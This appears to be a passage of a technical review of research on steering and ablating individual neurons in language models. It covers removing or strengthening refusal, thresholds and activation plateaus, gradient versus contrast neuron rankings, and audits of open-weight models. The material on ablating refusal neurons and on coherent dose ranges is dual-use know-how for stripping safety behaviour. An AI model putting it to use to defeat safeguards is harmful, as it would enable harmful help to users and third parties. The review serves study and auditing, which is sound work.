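| Unclear | Refusal | 7 (1%) |
| Refusal | Harmful compliance | 3 (0.6%) |

The listed changes add up to 77%, less than the reported 80%. In the largest group, the model stopped writing that it was unable to assist and instead wrote that the act was illegal and harmful. All three compliant replies still contained disclaimers.

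The main uncertainty is how to count the unclear replies. Some began in the requested format, such as an article, before changing course, and Liu and colleagues consider this group more worrying than the warnings. If every unclear reply counted as compliance, the compliance rate would be 19% instead of 0.6%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses. The warnings survived the ablation of 500 neurons, so they infer that the warnings come from pre-training and involve other parts of the network. They also report that the result replicated on 200 prompts from another benchmark, HarmBench. However, that test measured the refusal gap rather than classifying the replies. The gap is the average score of tokens that typically open a refusal minus the average score of tokens that open a compliant reply. It fell by 57%, which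 confirms that ablation changes the opening but doesn't confirm that the model still declines to help.

A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict the conclusion. Liu and colleagues counted 12 of 14 previously refused prompts as flipped to compliance after the same kind of ablation. That result would be practically impossible by chance if the true rate were 0.6%.

The scoring probably explains the difference between the two tests. The smaller test sorted 60-token replies into refusal and compliance, with no category for warnings. In the larger test, 76% of replies moved from refusal to a warning, an unclear reply or compliance. If the smaller test counted all of these as compliance, we would expect about 11 flips in 14, close to the 12 observed. The prompts may also have contributed, since they came from the set that Liu and colleagues had used to identify the neurons. The paper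 doesn't reconcile the two results, so this explanation is an inference. Still, the 12 flips are only weak evidence that the model gave harmful help.

### Small sets of neurons in aligned and base models

Independent work has found the same gap between refusal and harm in other models. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) ablated 0.1% of the neurons in eight aligned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On 100 harmful prompts, the average refusal rate fell from 87% to 27%. The paper's summary reports a reduction of more than half, but only six of the eight models had a reduction that large.

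The text stayed fluent, as measured by the share of word sequences that don't repeat, and accuracy on MMLU stayed within one point of normal. Both measures have the weaknesses described earlier.

Harmfulness rose much less than refusal fell. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 1 on a rubric designed to give little credit to empty compliance. The average score rose by 6% in the Llama models, where refusal fell from 88% to 33%, and by 31% in the Qwen models, where it fell from 87% to 20%. The larger rise in Qwen is also a reason not to take Liu's results as a general difference between the two families. Liu pushed single neurons in small models, and ablating a larger set can have a different effect.

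The refusal rates are uncertain. One of the paper's tables gives 43% for the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B and another gives 90% on the same benchmark. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to using fewer example prompts to choose the neurons in the first case, but the choice of neurons can't affect an unmodified model.

They then repeated the experiment on the base versions of the eight models, which have been through pre-training but not alignment training. Steering the corresponding neurons mostly changed the text's topic or phrasing and did not produce refusals. Herring and colleagues conclude that alignment training changes the function of these neurons, not the structure of the network.

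In both the base and aligned versions of a model, most of the neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts are in late layers, but the neurons themselves mostly differ between versions. Herring and colleagues compared two pairs of models in detail, and the base and aligned versions shared only 8.5% of their top 200 such neurons in one pair and 14% in the other.

The lack of an effect on refusal in the base models is also hard to interpret, because they refused only 12% of prompts on average, so their refusal rate could not fall by much. Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that refused most often, fell from 35% to 21%, a relative fall of 40%, which is larger than the 36% fall in one of the aligned models.

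A later study, *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), did remove refusal from base models. The three base models it tested refused 16 to 48% of the harmful prompts in one dataset. Removing less than 1% of each feed-forward network brought refusal below 1% on another set of prompts. One of the three was Qwen2.5-7B, where the ablation by Herring and colleagues had only lowered refusal from 20% to 16%. The two studies used different prompts and removed different components. Yu and colleagues also selected the components partly for how well the remaining network complied with harmful requests, so the result may exaggerate how separate refusal is from the models' other behaviour.

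### Many components can produce the same refusal

Yu and colleagues repeated their selection independently on the same model and found that pairs of results overlapped by only 26% on average. Each selection could produce refusals without the others, so none of them was the refusal mechanism.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, reached a similar conclusion by making models refuse more. They set rows of a model's weight matrices to zero. The paper calls these neuron rows, but each row produces one number in a layer's output, so they are not the same as neurons in the sense used here. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing a small share of rows raised the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime to 82–95%, while the model refused at most 8% of matched harmless requests.

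Two methods of choosing the rows both worked, although their selections shared only 3 to 6% of rows. The choice still mattered. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed equally many random rows in the same layers, refusal averaged between 0.3 and 27% across five kinds of harm, compared with 50 to 93% for the chosen rows. A consistent ranking did not guarantee a good choice, since one method ranked the rows almost identically whichever sample of text it used, yet zeroing its top rows had the opposite of the intended effect. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim only that their rows are sufficient and specific, not that they are necessary.

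As a side effect, the edit raised the refusal rate on a harder test of harmless requests from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on a test of grade-school mathematics by 22 to 34 points. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that both row selection and scoring rely on typical refusal openings, so a model that had learned only to begin like a refusal could pass. That explanation is less likely because the effect carried over to 45 categories of harm in a separate benchmark, but this doesn't rule it out.

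Refusal also seems to vary by subject. The rows that Eswar and colleagues selected for hate and for crime overlapped far more with each other than with the rows for medical or legal requests. When Liu and colleagues searched for neurons using prompts about suicide, 66% of the top neurons matched those from their general search. Ablating the general set changed the replies to seven of 17 suicide prompts from unclear to refusals. An intervention that weakens refusal on one subject may therefore leave it intact, or even strengthen it, on another.

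This redundancy is another reason why ablation poorly predicts the effect of a push. A model could keep refusing after an ablation because other components still produce refusals, but pushing a single neuron could stop the refusals.

### Does alignment training install the trigger?

Liu proposes that base models already contain a signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and that alignment training amplifies it until later layers use it to trigger refusal. On this account, intervening on a neuron works by imitating the amplified signal.

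Liu compared seven refusal neurons in base and aligned versions of the same models. The write directions of the Qwen neurons hardly changed (cosine above 0.998 between versions). But the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts grew, in one neuron by a factor of 1,650. An arithmetic neuron showed no such growth on the same kind of prompts.

The evidence for this account is weak. Liu gives amplification factors for only two of the seven neurons, and the other factor is 4. A large factor can also result from a tiny starting value. For example, a difference that grows from 0.001 to 1.65 increases 1,650-fold but gains less in absolute terms than one that grows from 1 to 4. The Llama neuron in the comparison had a rewritten write direction, so the account doesn't fit all seven, and a single arithmetic neuron is a weak control. Most importantly, Liu didn't reverse the amplification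 to see whether the trigger disappeared.

Other findings fit parts of the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found that all the weight changes above their detection threshold were in attention. The refusal gap grew from about 4 in the base model to about 16 in the aligned one. Attention could therefore be sending a stronger signal to neurons whose own weights have barely changed. This would also explain why Herring and colleagues found different top neurons before and after training, since a neuron can respond differently when its input changes.

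But training also changes the direction of the signal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that refusal directions from base models had only limited effect in their aligned versions. Those directions should have transferred well if training only amplified an existing signal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways: on example answers, on answers with written reasoning about safety, and on preferred and rejected answers. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Training with written reasoning produced the most distinct direction in all three models. The trigger may therefore depend on both how developers train the model and what it learned in pre-training.

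### Auditing open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can intervene on its neurons, so developers have reason to test for this before release. Liu proposes reporting two results for each model, the widest control window for coherent non-refusal and the highest rate of usable content:

| Model | Widest window, in write alignment | Highest rate of usable content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 88% |
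| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 to 0.60 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.50 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.44 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | closed | 0% |

Only Llama gave usable content, but the second column alone would make it and the Qwen models look similarly vulnerable. Reporting both columns is therefore better than reporting only a refusal rate. An audit should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe in this table.

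A zero in the table applies only to the neurons and requests that Liu tested. If intervening on a neuron produces no usable replies to 24 requests, the 95% interval for the true rate of usable replies extends to 14%. Auditors would need about 300 requests without a usable reply to bring the upper limit close to 1%, and they would need to test different kinds of harm separately.

Even when no push on a single neuron changes refusal while keeping the output coherent, other interventions can still weaken refusal. In Gemma-3-4B, which is such a case, Liu and colleagues ablated a set of 50 neurons and lowered the refusal gap by 39%. The same kind of ablation had no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

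Developers also need to repeat the audit after further training, because a list of sensitive neurons can soon be out of date. Yu and colleagues tracked refusal components through the early stages of alignment training, starting each search from the previous result. The overlap between successive results was 98% at first but fell to 78% after 20 checkpoints.

Retraining a model to strengthen refusal can also make it refuse harmless prompts. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on preferred and rejected answers, harmful replies to one set of adversarial prompts fell from 72% to zero, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked dangerous rose from 0.4% to 32%. Training with written reasoning left harmful replies at 8% and raised refusals of those harmless prompts only to 0.8%. None of the three methods spread refusal across many components while also preserving general ability and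 keeping refusal easy to correct with small edits.

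## Why a behaviour flips at a threshold, and why gradients miss the neurons that flip it

Pushing the language neuron in Qwen3-4B doesn't change the language of the answer until the push reaches the trigger. Greedy decoding makes some threshold inevitable even if the token scores change in proportion to the dose, because the output changes only when a Chinese token scores higher than an English one. But the scores don't usually change in proportion. Small changes to the residual stream often barely affect a trained model's output, and a slightly larger change can then alter it completely.

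### Plateaus and their edges

Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied them by blending the internal states from two prompts. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the other ended in "in" instead of "very". They took the two streams at the last token after the first layer, A and B, and replaced the model's stream with a mixture:

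mixture = A + α(B − A)

As α went from 0 to 1 in small steps, the final state of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. The scores of the likeliest next words ("quiet" for one prompt, "a" for the other) followed the same pattern. When the prompts meant nearly the same thing, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the stream has stable regions with sharp boundaries between them. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries sharpened with training and model size.

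A sharp boundary can build up from many mild steps. Suppose that 0 and 1 are stable states, and that each layer moves a state at position x between them to 3x² − 2x³. A state that starts at 0.4 is at 0.35 after one layer, 0.20 after three and 0.03 after five. A state that starts at 0.6 is at 0.65, 0.80 and 0.97 after the same numbers of layers. Real layers are far more complicated, but the experiments also show more pronounced plateaus when more layers lie between the change and the measurement.

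Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give newer evidence from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They moved the stream around a circle, which keeps its length constant, and measured how much the output of several layers changed per degree. Streams from real text lay in basins where the output changed slowly, and a ridge of rapid change separated the basins of two different tokens. Artificial streams with similar statistics mostly had no ridge between them. The height of the ridge alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 or higher, where 0.5 is chance. Artificial streams also behaved more like real ones as they passed through more layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction, mainly by the feed-forward blocks.

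Along steering directions for language, they found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, with English covering by far the widest range of angles. They adjusted the steering strength for each input so that the stream landed inside the Chinese basin. Compared with a fixed strength, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones. If the total number of tokens was about the same, the share of Chinese rose only from about 83% to 86%. The basins are therefore useful for choosing the steering strength, but a fixed strength already worked fairly well.

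### Resistance depends on direction

A plateau does not extend equally far in every direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured its extent by turning the stream without changing its length:

new stream = cos φ × old stream + sin φ × (a vector of equal length, at right angles to the old stream)

They did this at an early layer on 30 short texts and recorded how far the stream moved near the end of the network. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest φ at which this movement passes a set threshold.

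The hypothesis comes from a theory of how models store more concepts than their residual streams have dimensions. The concepts' directions overlap slightly, so each active concept also produces a small signal along many other concepts' directions. The network has to suppress these small signals while still responding to the concepts that are active. It should therefore respond more readily to a push along one concept's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two.

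To test this, they turned the stream towards mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the distances the stream has moved along the two directions when the plateau breaks, each divided by the distance needed along that direction alone. They fitted

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, mixtures break the plateau as easily as single directions. If p is larger, mixtures need a bigger push. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

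| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions optimized to change later layers as much as possible | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Main directions of variation in the stream | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
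| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The result for concept directions held in five other models, and p fell steadily towards 2 as the experimenters rotated those directions towards random ones. The effect is small, however. With p at 2.42, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to move the stream only 6% further than either direction alone to break the plateau, or about 32° if each alone breaks it at 30°. Sensitivity varies much more between single directions. On one measure of the change in output, the most responsive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive.

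That range makes it plausible that one neuron switches a behaviour while another with the same budget does nothing. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test neurons' write directions, and they accept that plateaus may reflect general robustness instead of error correction. Janiak and colleagues called Gemma a notable exception to their results, but the 2026 study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B with a different method. A weaker plateau could be another reason Gemma-3-4B is fragile.

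### Selecting a behaviour or computing it

Liu proposes that a push on one neuron carries the stream over a boundary of this kind, and that the push only has to select the new behaviour because the later layers already contain it. Liu adds that such neurons write off the readout axis, meaning almost at right angles to the direction along which the final readout separates the old behaviour from the new. The push then has little immediate effect on the scores, but later layers amplify it into a change of behaviour.

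The first part is convincing because one fixed write direction can't supply Chinese grammar or the product of 3 and 4. The backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues studied also shows that a signal can switch the language without resembling that language in the middle layers.

The evidence for off-axis writing is weaker. Liu reports cosines of 0.04 and 0.02 between the write directions of two refusal neurons in Qwen2.5-3B and the refusal readout direction, but notes that random pairs of vectors give similar values. By this test, almost any neuron would count as writing off-axis. In the model's 2,048-dimensional residual stream, cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.022.

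A small cosine doesn't rule out a direct effect either, because the pushes are so large. If a stream has length 120, a push of length 60 with a cosine of 0.04 to the readout direction moves the stream by 2.4 along that direction. A random stream of length 120 would typically have a component of about 2.7 along it, so the push could cancel most of that component or nearly double it.

A threshold can occur even when an intervention writes along the readout axis. The language direction that Liu and colleagues injected into Qwen3-4B lies on that axis, but at layer 18 it had no effect below a strength of about 30 and switched nearly every answer above 40.

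Liu also describes the multiplication neuron in Llama-3.1-8B inconsistently. The section on mechanism calls it a partial exception that works "by direct projection onto the readout axis". Elsewhere it is a leading example of a "silent gate", a neuron that writes in a direction off the axis, and a figure caption calls it off-axis. Both descriptions could be true if they refer to different readouts. The neuron's write direction might separate sums from products late in the network and still have no effect on the first token's score, since the product appears only at about the eighth token. Liu does not draw this distinction, so the paper's clearest case of control is poor evidence for off-axis writing.

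Liu also argues that if each neuron computed part of a behaviour, equal pushes on several neurons at once should add up, but the text collapses instead. The coherence budget already explains the collapse. Two pushes at right angles, each 1.2 times the budget, combine into one of 1.7 times the budget, which is past the point where text usually collapses. Liu reports a pair of neurons that did reinforce each other once the doses were adjusted.

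### How a flip can hide behind a zero gradient

Many methods for finding important neurons use gradients, which measure how fast a score would change if a neuron's activation rose slightly. If the score barely changes at first but changes steeply as the activation rises further, these methods can miss a neuron that controls the behaviour.

Let M be the behaviour margin, the score of the new behaviour minus the score of the old one. The behaviour flips when M rises above zero. For a small write alignment c, a second-order expansion gives

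M(c) ≈ M₀ + αc + ½βc²

Here M₀ is the margin before the push, α is the slope at the start and β is the curvature, which measures how the slope changes as the push grows. (This α is unrelated to the mixing coefficient above.) Suppose M₀ is −2. One neuron has α = 0 and β = 40, and another has α = 4 and β = 0:

| Write alignment | Margin, curved response | Margin, straight response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
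| 0.1 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.4 | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | +3.0 | 0.0 |

The first neuron flips the behaviour at an alignment of about 0.32, while the second only just reaches the boundary at 0.5. A gradient ranking still ranks the second neuron far higher, because it uses only α.

This example shows that gradients can fail, but it doesn't describe the language neuron well. With α at zero, the formula gives the same margin for positive and negative pushes, so both should switch the language, but only negative pushes do. Setting α to −3 moves the negative flip to −0.25, though a positive push would still flip the behaviour at 0.40. The real response must therefore be more lopsided than a quadratic with no slope.

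Liu's appendix supports this. An earlier fit combined pushes of both signs, which cancels any initial slope, however steep. When Liu fitted only the sign that works, a first-order response appeared. The margin at the first token crossed zero at an alignment of about 0.25, close to the measured trigger of 0.30. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that true controllers have a gradient near zero. Liu reports that the language neuron is in the bottom few percent by gradient, but a signed ranking would put it there even if its gradient were large in magnitude, because the neuron works only when pushed in the negative direction.

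The multiplication neuron fits the claim better. Among 61 neurons, the gradient ranked it last and the curvature ranked it first. Even so, that gradient refers to the next token, and the product comes several tokens later, so the low score may come from measuring too early. (Curvature also proved unable to predict triggers or to find new controllers.)

### Why gradients favour long write vectors

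A second bias comes from the length of the write direction. The gradient score of a neuron is

score = (gradient of M with respect to the stream) · v

Doubling the length of v without changing its direction doubles the gradient score and halves the coherence budget. For example, suppose the stream in a layer has length 120, and two neurons have write directions of length 0.8 and 1.6 that point the same way. The second neuron has twice the gradient score of the first. Their budgets are 150 and 75, and they collapse the text at 1.5 times the budget, which is a dose of 225 for the first and about 112 for the second.

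Liu concludes that gradient rankings favour neurons that are prone to collapse, which is true at a fixed dose. But the longer vector also halves the dose that flips the behaviour, so both neurons have the same control window in write alignment. The bias would matter in an experiment that gave every neuron the same dose, and dividing each score by the length of v would remove it. The bias doesn't show that neurons with long write vectors are worse at controlling behaviour.

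### Ranking by contrast between prompts

The alternative is to look for neurons whose activity differs between two kinds of prompt. For language, a researcher could ask "What is a computer?" in English and in Chinese, record every neuron's activation, and repeat this for other questions. A neuron that averages 0.2 on the English prompts and 3.1 on the Chinese ones has a difference of 2.9. The researcher ranks the neurons by the size of this difference, then intervenes on the top candidates to see which ones change the output language. This needs no gradients, and a neuron doesn't rank lower for writing in a direction other than the readout axis.

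The earlier ranking by Liu and colleagues penalized such neurons because one factor in its score was the direct effect on the readout, which may be why it missed the language gate. They included this factor because ranking by the difference alone mixes neurons that push in opposite directions. In their tests, ablating 50 neurons chosen by the difference alone had less effect than ablating 10. This mixing matters less when an experimenter pushes one neuron at a time and tries both signs.

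A large difference does not prove control, since a neuron may respond to Chinese text without influencing what the model writes. Liu therefore adds a filter that removes neurons likely to collapse the output.

Liu compared this approach with a gradient ranking on refusal in Qwen2.5-3B, testing about 20 neurons from each:

| Result | Gradient ranking | Contrast ranking with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Known controllers recovered | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
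| Coherent non-refusals, all neurons and requests | 18 of 480 (4%) | 54 of 456 (12%) |
| Coherent non-refusals, best neuron | 6 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Neurons with no effect | 15 of 20 | 0 of 19 |

The first row is weaker evidence than the others because the four known controllers came from a contrast search. Another such search should find them again, and the list could not have included controllers that only a gradient would reveal. The other rows record what happened when Liu pushed the neurons, though a single neuron accounts for 20 of the 54 successes. The comparison covers one behaviour in one model, and Liu limits the claim to gradients of the next token's score.

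The earlier paper's results count against a general rule that gradients miss the neurons that control behaviour. Liu and colleagues compared their contrast method with three gradient methods by ablating the top neurons from each and measuring the fall in the refusal gap. On both Llama models, the best gradient method reduced the gap more, whether they ablated 10 neurons or 50. With 50 neurons ablated in Llama-3.1-8B, the gap fell by 43% with the best gradient method and by 30% with the contrast method. Of the six models, the contrast method was clearly ahead at 50 neurons only in Qwen3-4B. However, ablation is a different test from pushing, and taking the best of three methods slightly favours the gradient methods. A fairer comparison would push a large random sample of neurons, find which ones control a harmless behaviour such as language, and then check where each method had ranked them.

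### Depth and the trigger

If later layers amplify the effect of an intervention until the behaviour flips, the trigger should depend on how many layers follow the neuron. Liu describes triggers of about 0.4 for refusal neurons near the middle of the network and higher triggers towards both ends.

The measurements hardly support this. Only nine neurons in the prospective test have a measured trigger, and only one of them is on the early side of the U, at a relative depth of 0.22 with a trigger of 0.67. The other eight lie between depths of 0.56 and 0.81. With Liu's own correction to one of these eight, the four shallower neurons have an average trigger of 0.47 and the four deeper ones 0.43, so triggers do not rise towards the end. Individual triggers range from 0.22 to 0.70, and two neurons at almost the same depth, in different models, have triggers of 0.22 and 0.67. The two Qwen neurons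 nearest the output never changed the behaviour, so they have no trigger.

### Recovery in mid-answer

Correction can also happen across tokens. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still on.

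Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller Llama and Gemma models recovered in under 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart. Recovery was most common at moderate steering strengths, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text repetitive.

The restart seems to depend mainly on the text already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. The steered model tried in only 2 to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time, so the steering hindered the correction. It is less clear what keeps the answer on topic afterwards. Giving the steered model an on-topic opening of matching length produced only about half the improvement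 that followed a real correction. Switching off 26 sparse-autoencoder features linked to staying on topic cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, so other parts of the network must contribute.

The largest model may have recovered most because it had more layers left to counteract the steering, not because of its size. McKenzie and colleagues steered it at layer 33 of 80, which left 47 layers, but they steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32, which left 13. They also counted only explicit restarts, so they missed any answer that returned to the subject without comment.

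If a model recovers from a single-neuron push, a behaviour that flipped early in the rollout can later flip back. This is probably uncommon in the small models Liu studied, because models of similar size rarely recovered here. Recovery is also less likely after a language switch than after a change of subject, because a Chinese answer to an English question is still on topic.

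## How often pushing an arbitrary neuron gives coherent text

Liu estimated the point of collapse from 24 random neurons per model, too few to show how common any particular effect is. *Neuron Persona Library*, an anonymous website inspired by earlier steering experiments by Sauers, reports the results of pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B, one at a time, and asking the model "Who are you?" Without a push, the model replies that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud.

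Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, 12,288 in each of its 36 layers. The experiment pushed each neuron up (adding its write direction) and down (subtracting it), giving 884,736 combinations of neuron and direction. The strength of a push is a multiple of the median length of the residual stream after the neuron's layer, excluding the prompt's first token. Each test started at strength 1.25 and, if the reply was incoherent, moved to 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5, keeping the coherent reply from the strongest push. A judge model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies into categories and rated them for coherence and weirdness.

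### What the number of retries implies

The census took 1,891,603 replies, so 1,006,867 of them were retries, or 1.14 per combination. No combination could have more than three retries, which means that at least 335,623 of them (38%) were incoherent at the strongest push. The same total also limits how many could have failed at the weaker strengths:

| Relative dose | Write alignment | Combinations with a coherent reply at this dose or a stronger one |
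|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.78 | at most 62% |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 43 to 93% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | at least 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | at least 62% |

(The alignments assume that the stream starts at right angles to the write direction.)

The true share of failures at 1.25 is probably well above 38%. It could be that low only if every neuron that failed at 1.25 also failed at 1.0 and 0.75. If, for example, half of the remaining failures had recovered at each weaker dose, 65% would have failed at 1.25.

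Text collapsed more often in the census than Liu's measurements would suggest. In Liu's four Qwen models, text collapsed at average doses of 1.37 to 1.65 times the coherence budget. If collapse doses in Qwen3-8B followed a bell curve around one of these averages, with the 29% spread that Liu found in Llama-3.1-8B, the census would have needed 0.3 to 0.6 retries per combination, at most about half the actual number. An average collapse dose of about 1.1 times the budget would better fit the total number of retries.

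Part of the difference may come from scoring. Liu's minimum for distinct word pairs is lenient about repetition and can miss scrambled text, so a judge that reads the replies should reject more of them. Qwen3-8B may also be more fragile than the models Liu tested. Running the word-pair test on the census replies would show how much of the difference comes from scoring.

The third row of the table shows that at least 62% of the combinations gave a coherent reply at a write alignment of 0.60 or higher. Liu's language and multiplication neurons flip behaviour at about 0.3, and refusal typically flips at about 0.45. Most neurons can therefore turn the stream further than a gate needs to without making the text incoherent. If most of them still don't control a given behaviour, it must usually be because their write directions don't affect it, rather than because the output collapses.

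### Other identities and off-topic answers

In 34,220 of the final replies (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For instance, pushing up one neuron in layer 7 produced the answer "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies (4.0%) were off topic. In 8,827 more (1.0%), the model still described itself as an assistant, but the judge rated the reply at least 6 out of 10 for weirdness.

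Between 3.9% and 7.7% of neurons can produce a new identity, depending on how many did so in both directions. Liu's search for a JSON gate found none among 1,200 neurons, but Liu was looking for one particular behaviour, whereas the census counted every identity, from a historical figure to a virus. The share of neurons that produce any particular identity must be far smaller.

A new identity is also weaker evidence of control than a change of language. "Who are you?" invites an answer of the form "I am a ...", and a push towards almost any noun could complete that sentence. The neuron in layer 7 might make the model represent itself as a virus, or it might only make words about smallpox more likely. Asking the pushed model what a computer is would help distinguish these two effects. If the answer were an ordinary definition with smallpox in it, the neuron would be adding a topic rather than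 changing how the model represents itself. The census used only one prompt, so none of its 34,220 cases yet counts as a gate.

The off-topic replies confirm that strong pushes often cause drift, which a count of repeated words can't detect. These replies were about as common as new identities.

The census is a poor guide to triggers because it keeps only the strongest coherent reply for each neuron. If a neuron produces a new identity at a dose of 0.5 but makes the reply drift off topic at 1.25, the census records only the drift. The 4% counts only identity changes at the strongest coherent dose, so the share of neurons that could change the identity at some dose may be larger.

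The labels are also uncertain because no human has checked them, and the replies are not fully reproducible. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies change if only the number of prompts processed together changes. Different groupings can change how the computer rounds its arithmetic, which is enough to change the next token when two candidates have almost equal scores. The identities seem more stable than the wording. When the makers reran 580 clear cases in three groupings, 536 (92%) reproduced. Less clear cases would presumably reproduce less often.

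### Choosing a neuron by what it writes

A researcher who wants a particular effect would not pick neurons at random. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether one can tell what a neuron does from what it adds to the residual stream. They did this work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

Earlier research mostly described neurons by the text that activates them, which makes many neurons seem to respond to a mix of unrelated subjects. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. It is active when a prompt asks about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron contributes the name "John", but an automated description of the text that activates it doesn't mention the name. The neuron also works by subtracting its write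 direction, like the language gate in Qwen3-4B.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts about 1% of the time or less. This is reassuring for steering, because pushing a neuron that adds two concepts would bring in the unwanted one too. However, the figure applies to the neuron's normal activity. If a neuron adds "John" at an activation of 5, forcing it to 150 adds a vector thirty times as long in the same direction, and later layers may treat the longer vector differently.

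Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If this holds for large pushes, an experimenter could take a write direction from a late layer, where Liu found several cases of text collapsing under small pushes, and add it at an earlier layer, where the text stays coherent under larger ones. The experimenter would have to adjust the size of the push to the length of the residual stream vector.

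The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that the write directions of selected neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained steering vectors did. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple search for similar meanings. The selection relied on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neuron, and the J-lens, a tool for interpreting what a neuron's write direction contributes to the output. It needed no labelled examples or further training.

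A column of the down-projection can steer a model as well as a vector that a researcher computed for the purpose. But this result is about neurons that an agent or a search selected from a very large number. It is compatible with a census in which only a few percent of pushes change the model's identity, because a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons can contain a good steering vector for each of many concepts even if most of its neurons are useless for any given one.

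Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in models trained to have hidden behaviours such as backdoors. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. This fits Liu's finding that alignment training hardly changed the write directions of refusal neurons in Qwen, though Liu studied different behaviours.

### Are neurons clean units?

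These studies are part of a wider dispute over whether single neurons are useful units for explaining a model. For years, many researchers thought they were not, because a neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In an early example from an image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. On this view, researchers must separate the concepts before they can explain the model, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

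*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field misread its evidence. It is by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original example of superposition. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

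Cammarata explains most neurons that seem to detect a mixture of unrelated things as having gradually extended what they detect. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated. Cammarata also found, across image models of very different sizes, that smaller models had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, while larger models had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

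The 90% figure is uncertain. It comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to voyages and steam engines in general, and whether that counts as one job or three is partly a matter of definition.

Tigges and colleagues, in the companion paper, tested descriptions of neurons more objectively. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. Research agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Prompting is therefore another way to raise a neuron's activity,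 and it leaves the rest of the network in a state that real text can produce. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

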